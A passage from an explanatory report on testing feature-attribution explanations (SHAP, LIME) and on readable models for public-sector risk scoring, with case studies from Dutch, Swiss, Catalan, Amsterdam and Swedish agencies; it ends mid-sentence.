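Suppose the agency's records also contain D, "has received unemployment benefit for over a year", and D equals L for every jobseeker. The training software has no reason to prefer one to the other. It could use only L, use only D, or divide the weight between them. If it splits L's weight and its interaction with age equally, the model becomes:

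Score = 10 + 10L + 10D + 10A + 10Q + 10LA + 10DA

The jobseeker still scores 70. The table shows how much each indicator contributes to the score in four versions of the model, measured against a person who has none of the indicators.

| How the model uses L and D | L | D | A | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L only | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Half the weight on each | 15 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| D only | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
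| Twice the weight on L, with the excess subtracted through D | 60 | −30 | 20 | 10 |

All four versions give every real jobseeker the same score. But the second version lists age first, and in the fourth, a year on benefits appears to protect people from unemployment.

In this example, merging L and D into one entry gives 30 points in every version. An analyst can therefore test for the problem by merging indicators that nearly determine each other and checking whether the order of the list changes. Real indicators usually overlap only in part, as age and years of work experience do, so the analyst has to decide which ones to merge.

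Overlap can also hide a protected characteristic. Wan and colleagues warn that if a model includes several indicators that depend on such a characteristic, those indicators can push the characteristic down the ranking and make it seem less important than it is. An auditor who reads only the top of the list would miss it.

#### Two ways to leave an indicator out

Kumar and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to SHAP's usual shortcut of treating the indicators as unrelated when it leaves one out. In the example, this means scoring people who have L but not D, who do not exist. The training data contained no such people, so the model's scores for them are arbitrary, yet those scores affect the list. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated in realistic cases but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations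 that SHAP uses. As a result, the explanations looked fair.

The alternative, the conditional method, takes replacement values only from people who match the jobseeker on the indicators that have already entered. This avoids creating people who could not exist, but it gives credit to indicators that the model does not use. The contributions without D, measured against the average over all jobseekers, were L 22.4, A 18.4 and Q 6. With D, the conditional method gives L 10.3, D 10.3, A 20.3 and Q 6, even if the model ignores D. L and D then add up to only 20.5 points. The analyst has to recompute the contributions with L and D as a single indicator to get back to 22.4.

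Other researchers have proposed a fix that uses knowledge of causes. If L is known to cause D, the calculation considers only the orders in which L enters first, and assigns no credit to D. Kumar and colleagues object that the list then depends on how much the analyst knows, or assumes, about what causes what.

### Repeating the run

LIME works from randomly altered copies of a case, so its list can change from one run to the next. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this instability a drawback of LIME and found SHAP more stable in its own comparison. However, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored how robust both methods' explanations of a neural network were, and on bank and credit data the average scores for both fell below the level it treats as highly unstable.

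Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary when the model and the person stay the same. They explained each case five times, using a new random reference sample of 100 records each time. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, with one type of neural network, two runs ranked different indicators first in 42.9% of comparisons. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, one on German credit applicants and one on diabetes, the indicator that most often ranked first did so in about 96% to 97% of runs. The software also sampled combinations of indicators at random, and the researchers could not fully control that step, so the reference sample may not account for all the variation.

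The order of the indicators changes easily when their contributions are close. If three indicators contribute 6.1, 5.9 and 5.8 points, a shift of 0.3 in one of them can change which comes first, although a caseworker would regard the three as equal. Hwang and colleagues found unstable rankings even for confident predictions, where the model gave a probability above 90% or below 10%.

An agency could make the lists repeatable by fixing the random seed, so that the software draws the same sample every time. The caseworker would then always see the same list, but another sample might still have produced a different one. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced the reference sample with a set of weighted typical records. Results varied much less from run to run, but on the borrowers' data, 78% to 90% of the top-three lists differed from those based on the full data by more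 than the study's benchmark.

### Comparing two methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared about which indicators came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. They paid little attention to differences in the number of points, because LIME and SHAP measure different things.

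The researchers turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. Suppose SHAP lists time out of work, age and qualification, in that order, while LIME lists age, time out of work and health. The lists share two of their three entries, so feature agreement is 2/3. No indicator has the same place on both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement counts the shared entries that push the score in the same direction on both lists.

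Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to records of 4,937 American defendants, with seven indicators each. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the indicators in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 indicators. Four of the six methods rely on the slope of the model's output and therefore suit neural networks, so the figure of 10 pairs does not apply to the tree-based models that some employment services use.

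Data scientists had no reliable way to settle such disagreements. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

A disagreement does not prove either method wrong. In the invented model, LIME's contribution for L ranges from 30 to 40 depending on how sharply the weights fall, and each figure is the correct answer to a slightly different question. The way the agency stores its data can also affect the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that grouping ages into bands can change SHAP's ranking, even when the classifier stays fixed.

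Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. In the version of the model that splits the weight between L and D, SHAP puts age first, with 20 points against 15 for each of the others. Switching off one indicator at a time also puts age first, with a drop of 30 against 20 for each of the others. Neither ranking shows that time out of work matters more than age once L and D are counted as one indicator. This is a reason for caution about training models so that explanation methods agree more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. Such training could remove disagreement as a useful warning sign without making the explanations more faithful.

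### Removing the listed indicators

In a removal test, the analyst sets the listed indicators to their reference values and reruns the model. If the list is faithful, the score should move much more than it does when the analyst removes the same number of unlisted indicators. In the original model, removing L and A lowers the score from 70 to 20, while removing Q lowers it by only 10.

Analysts need to remove overlapping indicators together. In the version with D, removing L and D together lowers the score by 40 points and removing age lowers it by 30, which corrects the misleading order on the list. Removing indicators one at a time can also make a faithful list look wrong. Suppose a different model adds 40 points if a person has L or D or both. For someone with both, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there. Removing both lowers the score by 40 points, which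 SHAP had correctly divided into 20 for each.

Another version of the test is to retrain the model without the top indicators and measure how much accuracy it loses. This avoids impossible records, but it tests a new model instead of the original. If the new model performs just as well, the remaining indicators contain the same information, although the original model may still have relied heavily on the ones the analyst removed.

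### Predicting the effect of a change

Contributions are a poor guide for a caseworker who wants to know whether a small change in a person's record would raise or lower the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its indicators. Suppose a jobseeker is 1 unit above average on one indicator and 10 units above average on another, so the product adds 10 points to the score. If the indicators are unrelated, Shapley values give each of them 5 points. The equal split is reasonable in that resetting either indicator to its average would remove all 10 points. But one more unit on the first indicator would add 10 points, while one more unit on the second would add only 1.

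Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose there are two models in which months out of work affect the score independently of everything else, and a jobseeker out of work for 12 months is compared with a reference person at 0 months.

- In the first model, every month adds 2 points, so 12 months add 24.
- In the second, every month adds 3 points up to the tenth and subtracts 3 after that, so 12 months add 30 − 6 = 24.

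SHAP gives months out of work a contribution of 24 in both scores. A thirteenth month would raise the first score by 2 points and lower the second by 3, but nobody could tell from the contribution whether another month would raise or lower a score.

The theorem covers every method with two properties. The contributions must add up to the gap between the person's score and the reference average, and if the model has no interactions, each indicator's contribution must depend only on its own part of the model. SHAP has both. Suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the contribution alone whether the model behaves in a certain way near the person's record, such as rising with each month. The theorem states that:

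specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it reports the behaviour as absent when it is absent. Both are worst-case values over all the models under consideration. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

#### Assumptions and replies

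The proof assumes that the family of models includes ones with bends like the one at month 10, which is true of neural networks but not of linear models. It also assumes that the indicator can take many values and that the reference data include values outside the small range in question.

Yes-or-no indicators fall outside the theorem, but they can cause similar problems. Suppose a model gives a younger person 20 points, or 10 if they have taken a training course, and gives a person over 55 30 points, or 40 if they have taken the course. Compared with a younger person who hasn't taken the course, a person over 55 who has taken it gets Shapley values of 20 for age and 0 for the course. The course gets 0 because it subtracts 10 points if it is counted before age and adds 10 if it is counted after. Yet without the course, this person would score 30 instead of 40. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values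 for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can give zero to an indicator that is relevant to a prediction and credit to one that is irrelevant.

The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanation methods do better on models trained on real data. They used five datasets of tables and three of images, with ten neural networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising an indicator would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the indicator at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on the tables. These results suggest that the problem can also affect neural networks trained on real data, but they reveal less about tree-based models with many yes-or-no indicators.

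A second reply is that SHAP was never meant to answer such questions, and that it correctly divides the gap between a score and a reference among the indicators. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) take this view in *The Attribution Impossibility*, though they prove a different limit on SHAP. The reply is a sound defence of the mathematics, but it does not help a caseworker who reads "months out of work: +24" and concludes that another month will raise the score.

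An analyst can answer the caseworker's question by running the model with 13 months in the record. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and show that enough runs can give a reliable answer. Testing one specific change takes a single run, while checking every combination of small changes in ten indicators might take about 20,000.

### Retraining the model

Models can predict equally well but use the indicators differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. The versions that use only L or only D are a simple case. If the agency retrains its model with a different random seed, the model could switch from one version to the other, and "over a year out of work" would disappear from every list without any change in the scores.

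Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of indicators by overall importance can avoid this. They require a ranking to be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of indicators. Suppose one model relies more on L and another, equally good, relies more on D. A complete ranking must put one indicator above the other, say L above D. If the ranking is also stable, it must put L above D for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. They checked the proof by computer and also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

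As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging each indicator's importance across them, and reporting a tie when two indicators cannot be reliably ranked. This suits general statements such as "time out of work is among the strongest predictors". It is less suited to explaining one person's score, because the agency computed that score with only one of the models.

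#### RisCanvi

Model multiplicity can affect the scores as well as the explanations. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Of its 43 indicators, 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as level of education. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 to find out how often equally good models would rate the same person differently. The outcome to be predicted was a return to prison under a new sentence within five years.

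They searched for simple models that add up whole-number points. They kept those whose error on the training data was within about one percentage point of the best they found and whose error rates differed little between groups of prisoners. This left 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

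Overall agreement can be 91% even though the models are divided on roughly 30% of people, because agreement is measured across pairs of models. The 78 models form 3,003 pairs. If 60 models rate a person low-risk and 18 rate the same person high-risk, then 60 × 18 = 1,080 pairs disagree and the other 64% agree. For overall agreement to be 91%, agreement on the people who divide the models has to average about 70%. Most of these people were close to the threshold.

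Agreement could have been much lower. Singh and Castillo derive the minimum agreement for any set of models with a given error rate. For 78 models that each misclassify about 35% of people, that minimum is about 54%. They suggest that the extra requirements they imposed, such as never letting progress in rehabilitation raise a score, made the models more alike.

The points for each indicator varied widely across the 78 models, even where the predictions agreed. Singh and Castillo did not compute lists of main indicators, but the lists would vary too, because in a model that adds up points, each indicator's contribution follows directly from its points. A prisoner whom all 78 models rate high-risk could therefore receive quite different reasons for the rating, depending on which model the prison chose.

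When models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score. Compared with the average single model, this reduced the share of non-returners wrongly rated high-risk from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of returners who were missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. They defend the policy by arguing that a wrongly high score harms the prisoner. In an employment service that gives extra help to people with high scores, the same rule would take help away from people on whom the models disagree.

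#### Fall risk in hospitals

Small changes in the outcome label can also reorder the indicators. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026) used about 54,000 admissions to three American hospitals to compare a tree-based model with a simple points model whose weights had to respect clinical rules. Patients counted as high-risk if nurses had consistently given them at least six targeted preventive measures, such as a bed alarm, in each three-day period. The researchers then varied this cut-off from four to eight and retrained both models on different parts of the data.

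In the tree-based model, the share of total SHAP importance for "requires assistance" with moving ranged from 11.00% to 35.15%. In the points model, no indicator's share varied by more than 2.88 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the points model, because the researchers calculated its shares from the weights alone, whereas average SHAP contributions also depend on how common each indicator is among the patients. The tree-based model was slightly more accurate, ranking a high-risk patient above a low-risk one 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the points model.

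### What a faithful list cannot show

Even a list that passes every test describes only the model. Wan and colleagues give the example of an explanation that lists being over 56 as a reason for a high risk of long-term unemployment. Being over 56 raised the algorithm's score, but testing whether it makes finding work harder would require evidence about employers and jobseekers.

#### Whether help would make a difference

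A risk score estimates what will happen without a particular intervention. Suppose 100 jobseekers each have a 70% chance of staying out of work, which intensive support would reduce to 65%. Another 100 each have a 40% chance, which the same support would reduce to 20%. If the service has 100 places and gives them to the people with the highest scores, it can expect to help 5 people into work, instead of the 20 it could expect to help in the other group. A list could accurately explain all 200 scores without showing which group would benefit more from support.

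Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, set out the problem for judges who decide whether to require cash bail. They divide defendants into four types:

| Type | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested if the judge requires bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A conventional risk score groups "preventable" and "hopeless" defendants together, because both would be rearrested if released without bail. It also groups "backlash" defendants with the safe ones, although bail would harm them.

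Nobody can observe a defendant's type, since each defendant experiences only one decision. Imai and colleagues used 9,855 cases from a trial in Utah, in which judges saw a risk tool's recommendation for only some defendants, chosen at random. When the tool favoured release but the judge did not see its recommendation, 14.0% of defendants given cash bail were rearrested, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. Bail may have increased rearrests, or judges may have required it of people who were already more likely to be rearrested. To separate these explanations, Imai and colleagues adjust for all the information the judges had and assume that nothing else affected both the decision and the outcome. An agency that has only its risk scores and past outcomes can't make this adjustment.

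#### Whether the label and the records are right

The fall-risk study used preventive care as its label because falls were rare and nurses' precautions had prevented an unknown number of them. Of the 498 admissions with a recorded fall, 108 were in the group labelled low-risk. The hospitals' existing assessment gives 5 points for a fall in the six months before admission, while the new points model gives 0. A list that accurately reflected the new model would therefore leave out earlier falls, and a nurse could not tell from it whether they matter little for predicting future falls or matter little only for predicting the preventive care that patients received.

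A list also can't include what the agency never recorded. If the jobseeker with a score of 70 has an unrecorded job offer for next month, the model gives the same score and reasons as it would without the offer. A recorded indicator can also stand in for a missing one. Suppose the agency does not record who looks after a sick relative, and carers tend to have had many short jobs. The list may then show "short previous jobs", and a counsellor who tries to help with job retention would be working on the wrong problem.

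### A testing procedure

Before testing the real model, the analyst can run the explanation software on a small invented model, such as the one with L, A and Q. If the results differ from the contributions worked out by hand, the code or its settings are wrong. The analyst then selects a few hundred past cases, including some near the threshold and some with rare indicators, and keeps the model fixed throughout. There is no accepted pass mark, so the agency should decide in advance how much change it will tolerate.

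1. Compute each list against at least two other plausible reference groups. If the main entries change, the list is valid only for a particular comparison. The agency has to choose the one that fits the caseworker's question and state it on the screen.
2. Repeat each run about ten times with new random samples. If the top entries change, the list partly reflects chance. The analyst can use larger samples or, for tree-based models, the exact method. If two entries still swap places, the display should show them as equal.
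3. Explain the same cases with a second method, and compare the entries, their order and their direction. If the methods disagree, the analyst should look for overlapping indicators, interactions or different reference groups. An entry that raises the score under one method and lowers it under the other should stay off the caseworker's screen until someone has found out why.
4. Set the listed indicators to their reference values, first singly and then in related groups, and rerun the model. If the score hardly moves even when whole groups are removed, the list does not reflect the model and the agency should not use it. If only the group removals move the score, the indicators overlap and should become one entry. If removing unlisted indicators moves the score more, the list is too short or names the wrong ones.

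## Choosing a model that can be read directly

Analysts have to test a list of main indicators because a separate method computes it from a model that nobody can read. An agency can avoid part of that work by using a directly readable model, whose own rules, points or curves show how it produces a score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models rather than "black boxes", which are either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by their owners.

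### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

When records consist of meaningful fields, such as age or number of past offences, simple and complex models often predict about equally well. Agencies often choose a complex model because they expect it to be more accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. In a project on failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. These examples don't prove that a simple model will always do as well, so each agency has to compare models on its own data.

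Rudin also argues that a separate explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, the agency could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones. An explanation can also give the same result as the model but use the wrong indicators. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, a rule based on race could closely match its predictions even though the model never uses race.

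This objection applies more directly to LIME, which fits an imitation model, than to SHAP, whose contributions add up exactly to the score. Rudin's further objection, that explanations leave out too much, applies to both. Her example is a method that highlights the parts of a photograph an image classifier relied on. It highlights nearly the same parts as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The entry "months out of work: +24" in the previous section was incomplete in the same way.

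Caseworkers and judges often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and decide how much to adjust for it. An agency could also reveal the omission by publishing a black box's inputs, but judges still wouldn't know how many points a comparable fact is worth.

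The last part of the argument is about clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 130 inputs is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three inputs it is about 3%. This is a reason to use fewer inputs, since a readable model with 130 inputs would have just as many errors, although staff could trace their effects more easily.

A model can also have a simple form and still be too large to read. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The Colorado child-protection model described earlier was a linear regression, but it had 461 indicators, so screeners still needed a shortened list. Even in a readable model, overlapping indicators can make the weights misleading, just as they distort lists for complex models.

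### Points tables

In a points table, staff look up the person's values and combine the points by a fixed rule. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used one from 2012 to 2023 to look for students who claimed the grant for living away from home but actually lived with their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the full formula:

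Risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

- R₁ depends on the type of education: 1.2 for the lowest two levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the next two, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.
- R₂ depends on age and on the distance between the student's address and the parents' address.
- R₃ adds up to 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's records and in the municipal register. For most combinations it is zero.

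The table shows some of the scores for students aged 19 or 20 when R₃ is zero. DUO classed scores of 60 to 79 as high risk and scores of 80 or more as very high.

| Distance from parents | R₂ | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 110 | 132 | 110 | 88 |
| 1–2 km | 85 | 102 | 85 | 68 |
| 5–10 km | 65 | 78 | 65 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 40 | 48 | 40 | 32 |
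| 50–500 km | 20 | 24 | 20 | 16 |

A 19-year-old in level 2 vocational education who lives 1.5 km from her parents scores 102. Her age and distance give 85 points, and her type of education raises this by a fifth. An official can give these reasons without any explanation software, and can also look up what would change the result. If she lived 15 km away, she would score 48, a medium risk.

The effect of education still varies with distance. The gap between a vocational and a university student is 34 points at 1–2 km but 8 points beyond 50 km, because R₁ multiplies the other points. A letter that listed a fixed number of points for "type of education" would hide this variation.

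### Small decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or the final score. Denmark's employment service has used a tree with only five variables. If each variable were a single yes-or-no question, the tree would have at most 2⁵ = 32 endings, few enough for an analyst to check every one.

Two questions can approximate the invented employment model from the earlier sections. The scores below use the same population as before, and each is the average for all jobseekers who give the same answers.

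| Out of work for over a year? | Over 55? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | — | 16 |
| Yes | No | 34 |
| Yes | Yes | 64 |

The jobseeker who scored 70 in the full model scores 64 in the tree because they have been out of work for over a year and are over 55. A counsellor can see that these two factors count for more together, which the list "L 30, A 20, Q 10" did not show. But the tree ignores qualifications, and it ignores age for anyone who lost a job recently.

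Some answers on a person's route lower the score. For the jobseeker who scores 34, the answer "55 or under" kept the score down. To tell whether an answer raised or lowered the score, the counsellor has to compare the score with the one on the neighbouring branch. Trees also make scores jump at cutoffs. A 55-year-old and a 56-year-old can differ by 30 points, while a 56-year-old and a 64-year-old get the same score.

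### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine replaces the fixed weights of a linear model with curves. The software learns one curve per indicator, so that risk can, for example, fall with income up to a point and then rise. It builds the curves in many small steps, each correcting some of the remaining error, and adds a limited number of terms for pairs of indicators:

Total = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

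Here β₀ is a constant, fᵢ(xᵢ) is the height of indicator i's curve at the person's value, and fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the extra amount for a pair. The model converts the total into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−total). To explain a case, the software reads off each height, as in this invented example:

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.4 |
| Age 57 | +0.5 |
| Insured income of 7,000 francs | +0.2 |
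| 20 months of earlier contributions | −0.1 |
| Age and income together | +0.3 |
| **Total** | **−0.5** |

The total of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 38%. The model calculates the probability from these same amounts, so the full list is necessarily an accurate account of how it reached the result. If the agency shortens the list, it also has to decide whether to show the pair as its own entry.

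The amounts can't be read as percentage points, because their effect on the probability depends on the person's total. Without the 0.5 for age, this person's probability would fall by 11 percentage points, from 38% to 27%. Removing the same 0.5 from a total of −3.5 would lower the probability by only about one point.

### The Swiss comparison

The philosopher Tim Räz tested how much accuracy an employment service would lose by using a readable model. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* uses about 1.03 million records of Swiss jobseekers from 2014 to 2019, with 57 indicators. It counts jobseekers as long-term unemployed if they received benefits in each of their first 12 months, and about 20% did. Räz trained each model on one year's data and tested it on the next year's, reserving 2019 for the final test.

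The measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed above one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The three complex models each combine hundreds of decision trees.

| Model | Readable? | Average AUC, 2015–2018 | AUC, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.7486 | 0.7589 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.7648 | 0.7593 |
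| Random forest | No | 0.7533 | 0.7435 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 0.7690 | 0.7504 |
| Extreme gradient boosting (XGB) | No | 0.7723 | 0.7619 |

Räz concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is real but small. Out of 10,000 pairs of jobseekers in 2019, XGB would correctly rank about 26 more than the explainable boosting machine and 30 more than logistic regression, a linear model that many employment services already use. Logistic regression was further behind in the earlier years, and Räz could not explain why the gap narrowed, so the 2019 result is weak evidence that the simplest model is enough.

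The comparison has other limits. Räz tuned XGB and the boosting machine but took the settings for the other two complex models from earlier work, so those two might perform better with tuning. He deliberately kept the number of pairs in the boosting machine low. Some fields may have been filled in after the outcome was partly known, which would make all five models look better than they would be in use.

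#### Making the model smaller and smoother

The full boosting machine had 57 curves and 30 pairs, far more than a caseworker could keep in mind. Räz removed the least important indicators in steps. Dropping up to a third of them reduced accuracy only slightly, and a version with only five indicators still had an AUC of just under 0.74 on the 2015 data, compared with 0.768 for the full model. An agency could get most of the predictive performance from a model that fits on one page.

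Some curves also had spikes. The curve for insured income jumped up and down at low incomes, which an expert on the data judged to be an artefact. If a jobseeker's income fell on a spike, the explanation would accurately reflect the model, but no counsellor could justify it. Smoothing the curves removed the spikes but made the model slightly less accurate. On the smoothed income curve, risk rose up to about 4,000 francs, fell until 6,000 and then rose again.

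#### Fairness between age groups

Räz set a threshold that caught 80% of those who became long-term unemployed. With a 30-indicator version of the model, reaching that many would mean targeting about 49% of all jobseekers. False alarms were more common among older jobseekers. He then gave three age groups separate thresholds to equalize the false positive rate, the share flagged among those who did not become long-term unemployed. This brought the groups' rates much closer together, but the model then caught only 66% of the long-term unemployed.

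The adjustment leaves the curves unchanged and works with any type of model. But as with Allegheny's age rule, an explanation of a recommendation would have to mention the separate thresholds.

An agency can repeat this comparison before committing to a model. It trains the best complex model it can as a benchmark, along with two or three readable ones, and tests them all on data from a later year. It should then compare the people each model would select at the agency's actual capacity, because it can't tell from a small difference in AUC how many of those people would change. If the readable model selects nearly as many people who need help as the complex one, the agency has little reason to use the complex one.

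### The Dutch student-finance profile

DUO's formula was readable, but the agency could not show that its points were right. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an investigation DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, traces the profile to workshops in 2010. Staff chose the indicators from experience and common sense, and analysts set the weights using data on 934 students. DUO had no record of how those students were chosen. If staff had picked them by hand, groups they already checked more often could have received higher weights and then even more checks.

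Algorithm Audit tested the indicators on two random samples, of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Inspectors had found misuse by about 14 students (3.6%) in the first sample and 11 (3.8%) in the second, which is very few to divide among four types of education, five age bands and nine distance bands. Misuse was consistently linked to some distance bands, but not consistently to age, and it was linked to type of education only in 2014. The samples also did not support using six risk categories instead of two.

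Yet the process as a whole found misuse in 38.9% of the students it selected in 2014, about ten times the rate in the random sample. A process can therefore have a high success rate even when it uses indicators with little evidence behind them, especially if one strong indicator and the staff's own selection account for much of that success.

The profile also affected groups very unequally. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used group statistics from Statistics Netherlands and found that students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high-risk by the formula, mainly because they were more likely to be in the lowest levels of vocational education and to live near their parents. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse.

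Staff decisions widened the gap in a way that nobody could have learned from the formula. When officials chose whom to visit from the ranked students, they selected those with a non-European background 6.2 times as often. Algorithm Audit found that even among students rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected for a check. The investigators found no sign of deliberate discrimination. But staff had work instructions to look for students living close to their parents, so distance counted in both the formula and the selection.

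The indicators had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about the risk of bias. In 2019, DUO checked whether the profile discriminated directly and concluded that it did not, because migration background was not an indicator. Finding the indirect effect required combining the formula with data on the students themselves.

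When such data are unavailable, analysts can look for groups that the model rates very differently. Holstege and colleagues sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters using only the three indicators and the risk ratings. In one cluster, 50% were rated high-risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In another, all university students, the figures were 3% and 10%. Clustering helped the researchers identify groups to investigate, but they still needed the group statistics on migration background to find out whom the formula had affected.

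In 2024 the Dutch government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated European data protection law.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more care over fairness. Its Smart Check model was an explainable boosting machine that screened welfare applications for errors, intended to help the city investigate fewer people and find more genuine problems. The city's entry *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register describes how an enforcement officer checked each flagged application before any investigation, and another employee made the final decision.

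The model used 15 indicators, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and excluded gender, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some indicators but still opposed the project, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

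The city gave journalists the code and ran tests for them on the real data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
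| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on every measure except the last, the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged, which was higher for Dutch applicants. If the groups differ in how often an investigation is warranted, reducing one of these gaps can widen another. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

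To do this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, those with a Western nationality counted for more and those with a non-Western nationality for less. Among applicants who had not, the weighting was reversed. On past applications, the change removed most of the gap by nationality, but Lighthouse Reports found that it also made the model less fair to full-time parents.

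The city then used the model on live applications in the summer of 2023. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, while the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. The city shelved the project that November. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the remaining biases, but the model had also failed at its main purpose.

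One likely cause of the extra investigations was poor calibration, meaning that predicted rates did not match observed ones. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of applicants. If the true rates were 50% in training and 7% in use, and nothing else differed, an applicant who scored 0.56, the city's threshold, would have had only about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy. Correcting this would change the model's constant but none of its curves, so an analyst could study every curve without noticing the problem.

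A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases.

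## Presenting the reasons to caseworkers and in decision letters

The wording of a computed and tested list of main indicators can mislead people even when every number is right. The Swedish Public Employment Service (Arbetsförmedlingen) had this problem with the letters it sent to jobseekers starting in 2020.

### The Swedish tool and its letters

In 2019 the Swedish government decided that the service should use a statistical tool to make its assessments more consistent and accurate. The service launched the tool in 2020 together with Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers get guidance or training from a provider they choose. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, the linguistics researcher Alexander Berman compares how the tool worked with the reasons jobseekers received.

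The service trained the neural network on 1.1 million records from a ten-year period, each describing a jobseeker at a particular moment. The network estimated probabilities for 14 future employment statuses. The tool added up two of them, permanent work and fixed-term or part-time work, to get the person's chance of having a job within six months. It then combined this job chance with the time the person had been unemployed, using thresholds, and reached one of three outcomes:

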